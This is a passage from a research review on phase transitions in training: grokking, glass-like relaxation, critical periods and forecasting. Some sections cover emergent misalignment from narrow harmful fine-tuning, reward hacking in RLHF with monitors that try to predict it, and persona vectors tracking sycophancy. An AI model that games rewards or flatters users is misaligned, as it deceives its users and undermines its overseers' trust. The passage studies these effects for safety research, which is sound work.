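Nanda and colleagues studied grokking mainly at one modulus, which can't show whether it is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, varied the modulus *p* and treated it as the size of the system. They trained a two-layer transformer at 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, with ten different shares of the possible pairs as training data and 50 seeds for each combination. As the internal measure, they took

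$$m = \ln\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_5}{p_6 + \dots + p_d}$$

where *p*₁ to *p*<sub>d</sub> are the shares of the representations' variance along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. If the top five directions hold half the variance, *m* is 0. If they hold 90%, it is 2.2.

The change from low to high *m* became steeper as the modulus grew. The curves for different moduli of a statistic similar to the Binder cumulant crossed at a training share of about 0.39. In a finer follow-up test with six moduli up to 397, the crossings moved to about 0.42, but their spread shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

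Bi and colleagues also tested whether the peak variation in *m* between seeds kept growing with size, as at a true transition, or levelled off. They fitted a curve of each kind and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score based on closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The growing curve had the better AIC by 11.4 points in the first test and 16.8 in the second. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference depends only on the errors. If each fit used one peak per modulus, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the growing curve's in the first test and 16 times in the second. That is decent evidence against this particular levelling curve, but the second comparison would then rest on six points.

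The fixed limit of 40,000 training steps could also have affected the boundary. With batches of 512 pairs and 40% of the pairs in training, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes through the data at a modulus of 53, but only about 325 at a modulus of 397. Some runs that appear to be on the wrong side of the boundary might need more time. The researchers averaged *m* over the last 40 measurements to capture a settled state, but these cover only 1,000 steps, too few to reveal a slow drift. Repeating the test with ten times as many steps would show whether the boundary moves.

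Even a boundary that stays fixed would be a boundary in the share of training data, not in training time, so it wouldn't show that the jump in test accuracy within one run is itself a phase transition.

### Slow relaxation as a rival account

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares grokking to glass. A liquid that cools too fast gets stuck in a disordered state, then moves slowly towards a more stable one. On this view, the training loss falls so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising solution, then drifts slowly towards a generalising one.

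To test this, Zhang and colleagues estimated the volume of possible weights that gives each combination of training loss and test accuracy. The logarithm of that volume is the entropy. In a first-order transition, like the freezing of water, two states can coexist with a barrier between them. Here a barrier would appear as a shortage of weights with intermediate test accuracy. They found no such barrier in their transformers, trained on arithmetic modulo 67, and generalising solutions took up far more volume than memorising ones. An optimiser they built to seek high-entropy solutions almost eliminated the delay between memorisation and generalisation without constraining the size of the weights. Weight decay therefore can't be the only way to get a network from memorising to generalising, though it may still drive that change in ordinary training.

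Measuring volumes shows which solutions are available, but not how training moves from one to another. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), which builds on the glass account, also makes this point. Ordinary training stays in a small, poorly generalising region for a long time even though better solutions are accessible. The entropy analysis attributes this delay to weak gradients but does not directly describe the movement between solutions.

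Bi and colleagues argue that shared crossings and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zhang and colleagues reject a first-order transition, while Bi and colleagues leave open whether theirs is first-order. One of Bi and colleagues' statistics turned negative at the two largest moduli, which hints at a first-order transition. However, the 50 seeds formed a single cluster there, and a clear first-order transition should produce two, one for each coexisting state. A continuous transition would be compatible with both studies. The experiment with longer training would be a good way to distinguish a transition from slow relaxation, since slow relaxation should let more and more runs cross the boundary as training continues.

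The word "grokking" may also cover more than one process. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the gap between training and test error closed late and suddenly in a linear network trained on noisy data. The network learns one direction and stays there until random noise in the updates pushes it out to learn another. It can't memorise its training set, so replacing a memorised solution can't be what ends the delay.

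### Fine-tuning that spreads misbehaviour

Language models show a similar lag between internal change and behaviour during emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) looked for rapid transitions during this kind of fine-tuning. They measured statistically how much the model's outputs changed between checkpoints, and used another language model to score properties described in plain English.

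*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) found that the model's behaviour changed substantially later than the peak of the gradient norm. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, so it measures how strongly the loss pushes on the weights. The paper also describes a 2025 study with rank-1 adapters, in which models of several families and sizes learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

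A rank-1 adapter freezes the original weights *W* of a layer and trains only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\mathsf T}$$

The adapter can change that layer's output only along the direction of *b*, whatever the input, so researchers can compare this direction across checkpoints to see when it turns. *b* could reach its final direction while it was still very short, and the model's answers would then hardly change until *b* had grown.

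Behaviour can change after the gradient norm peaks without any hidden mechanism causing the delay. Suppose the weights move along one direction at a speed that follows a bell curve over time, with its peak at step 100 and a standard deviation of 20 steps. Half the total movement is complete at the peak. If the model starts giving misaligned answers once 90% is complete, its behaviour changes at step 126, simply because the speed peaks before the distance covered reaches that threshold. The gradient norm could still serve as a warning, but its early peak doesn't show that a representation of misalignment formed first. Showing this would require measuring the direction and the answers at the same checkpoints.

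### From order to cause

Researchers who argue that a phase causes a behaviour usually rely on three premises:

1. The phase comes before the behaviour.
2. Blocking the phase removes the behaviour.
3. The block doesn't affect the behaviour in any other way.

If all three hold, the behaviour depends on the phase, at least in that type of network and training. But the phase alone may not produce the behaviour, which may need other changes as well.

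When an internal change comes before a change in behaviour, the order alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. One example is neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all the examples in a class draw together around a single point. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes experiments in which neural collapse appeared during memorisation, before the network generalised. But the network still generalised when researchers suppressed the collapse, so neural collapse isn't necessary for grokking. It might still contribute when it does occur, because a network that is prevented from generalising in one way may do so in another.

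The third premise, that nothing else changes, is the hardest to meet. It can't be met literally, because any change to training alters all later weights to some extent. Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT, for example, supported the second premise but also reduced attention to nearby words in general. A more realistic requirement is a control that disturbs the network about as much as the intervention does but leaves the phase intact.

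### Damage that later training doesn't repair

Some experiments alter the training data instead of a mechanism inside the network. Achille and colleagues (2019) found that degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. They called the period when the network was sensitive to this a critical learning period. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this as one example of a method in which researchers start several runs from the same checkpoint, change one factor and compare the resulting networks.

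Degrading the data late in training is a useful control because it shows that the damage doesn't depend only on the total amount of bad data. For a fair comparison, the learning rate also has to be the same in both periods. Otherwise, a network given bad data early might get clean data only after the rate has fallen.

The experiment supports a causal claim about the timing of the data, but it doesn't establish that a particular internal phase has to occur during the critical period. Early defects alter the inputs to every layer, the gradients and the starting point for all later training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any single mechanism. A better test would identify a structure that normally forms in the critical period, train several networks on the same defective data, build the structure into half of them by hand, and check whether this prevents the damage.

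Later work agrees that early training can have lasting effects. Frankle and colleagues (2020) restarted training from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise in the updates. They then looked at the loss along the straight line between the resulting weights. One way to write the barrier between two networks *A* and *B* is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\big(\alpha w_A + (1-\alpha) w_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(w_A) + L(w_B)\big)$$

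If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 but the loss peaks at 0.9 between them, the barrier is 0.8. Runs that separated early sometimes ended with a barrier between them, but runs that separated later tended not to. Some aspect of the outcome had therefore become fixed by the time the later runs separated.

Two networks on opposite sides of a barrier can be equally good, so a fixed outcome isn't the same as damage. The absence of a barrier also doesn't prove that two networks use the same mechanism. Bruijns and colleagues (2026) showed a model one task before another, in unequal amounts, and the model developed separable circuits for them. This lasting effect of the data order made later attempts to train the model to refuse one of the tasks more precise.

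The length of an early disturbance also matters, as researchers found when they suppressed syntactic attention in BERT. Describing a critical period only as "early" is therefore too vague. To locate the period, an experiment has to vary both when the disturbance starts and how long it lasts.

### Forecasts on new runs

If an internal change reliably precedes a change in behaviour, it should work as a warning. A fair test would fix the measure, the alarm threshold and the predicted event before the training run begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, because researchers study a finished mechanism, design a measure for it and then apply the measure to saved checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a network will grok.

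Kumar and Sankaranarayanan came closer, since they fixed the window before training the 20 new networks. All 20 reached 90% held-out accuracy within the window while keeping perfect training accuracy and a nearly flat loss. With only 20 runs, a failure rate of up to about 14% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. A more serious limitation is that every network generalised, so the experiment can't measure how often a good refit would give a false alarm in a network that never generalises. Results for deeper networks were less consistent. With a modulus of 31, nearly all of them met a joint criterion fixed in advance, but with moduli of 47 and 61 they rarely did.

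*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Abahana and colleagues (2026) on language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tried to predict reward hacking, which they defined as a rise in reward while the quality of the answers falls for human users. Their predictive model used signals such as the reward model's uncertainty, how far the policy had drifted and how varied its outputs were. Its area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) was 0.82. This means that in 82% of pairs made up of one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher risk score. Random scoring would do this in 50% of pairs.

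An 18% error rate on pairs can mean many more errors in practice. Suppose the risk scores for checkpoints that are about to show reward hacking and for harmless ones follow normal distributions with equal spread. A threshold that catches 80% of the real cases then also flags about 33% of the harmless ones. If 50 out of 1,000 checkpoints are about to show reward hacking, the monitor gives 40 correct warnings and about 310 false ones.

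Drift and output variety describe what the policy does, and the uncertainty belongs to a separate reward model, so these signals also aren't internal in the way a representation or a circuit is. The result is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that an internal phase came before the behaviour.

Other forecasts use internal signals more directly. In one study, the activity of features linked to particular personas predicted whether a fine-tuned model would become broadly misaligned. In another, movement along a "persona vector", a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, correlated strongly with personality changes during fine-tuning. Steering the model along the vector during training also limited how much of the trait it picked up, evidence that the direction affects behaviour as well as tracking it. The survey gives no error rates for either method, and a correlation across fine-tuned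 models would not show how many training steps in advance a developer would be warned.

Some forecasts have succeeded without any internal measure. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Varma and colleagues (2023) reasoned that in grokking, the memorising and generalising circuits compete on how efficiently they use their weights. From this they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on too little data. Their prediction concerns the conditions under which generalisation disappears, not the step at which it begins.

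The missing test would take little compute on modular addition. Within the same number of steps, networks generalise on only one side of the boundary that Bi and colleagues found at a training share of about 0.4. Researchers could choose a refit accuracy as the alarm threshold on one set of seeds, then apply it unchanged to new seeds on both sides of the boundary. They could then count the missed cases and false alarms, and measure how many updates in advance the correct alarms came.
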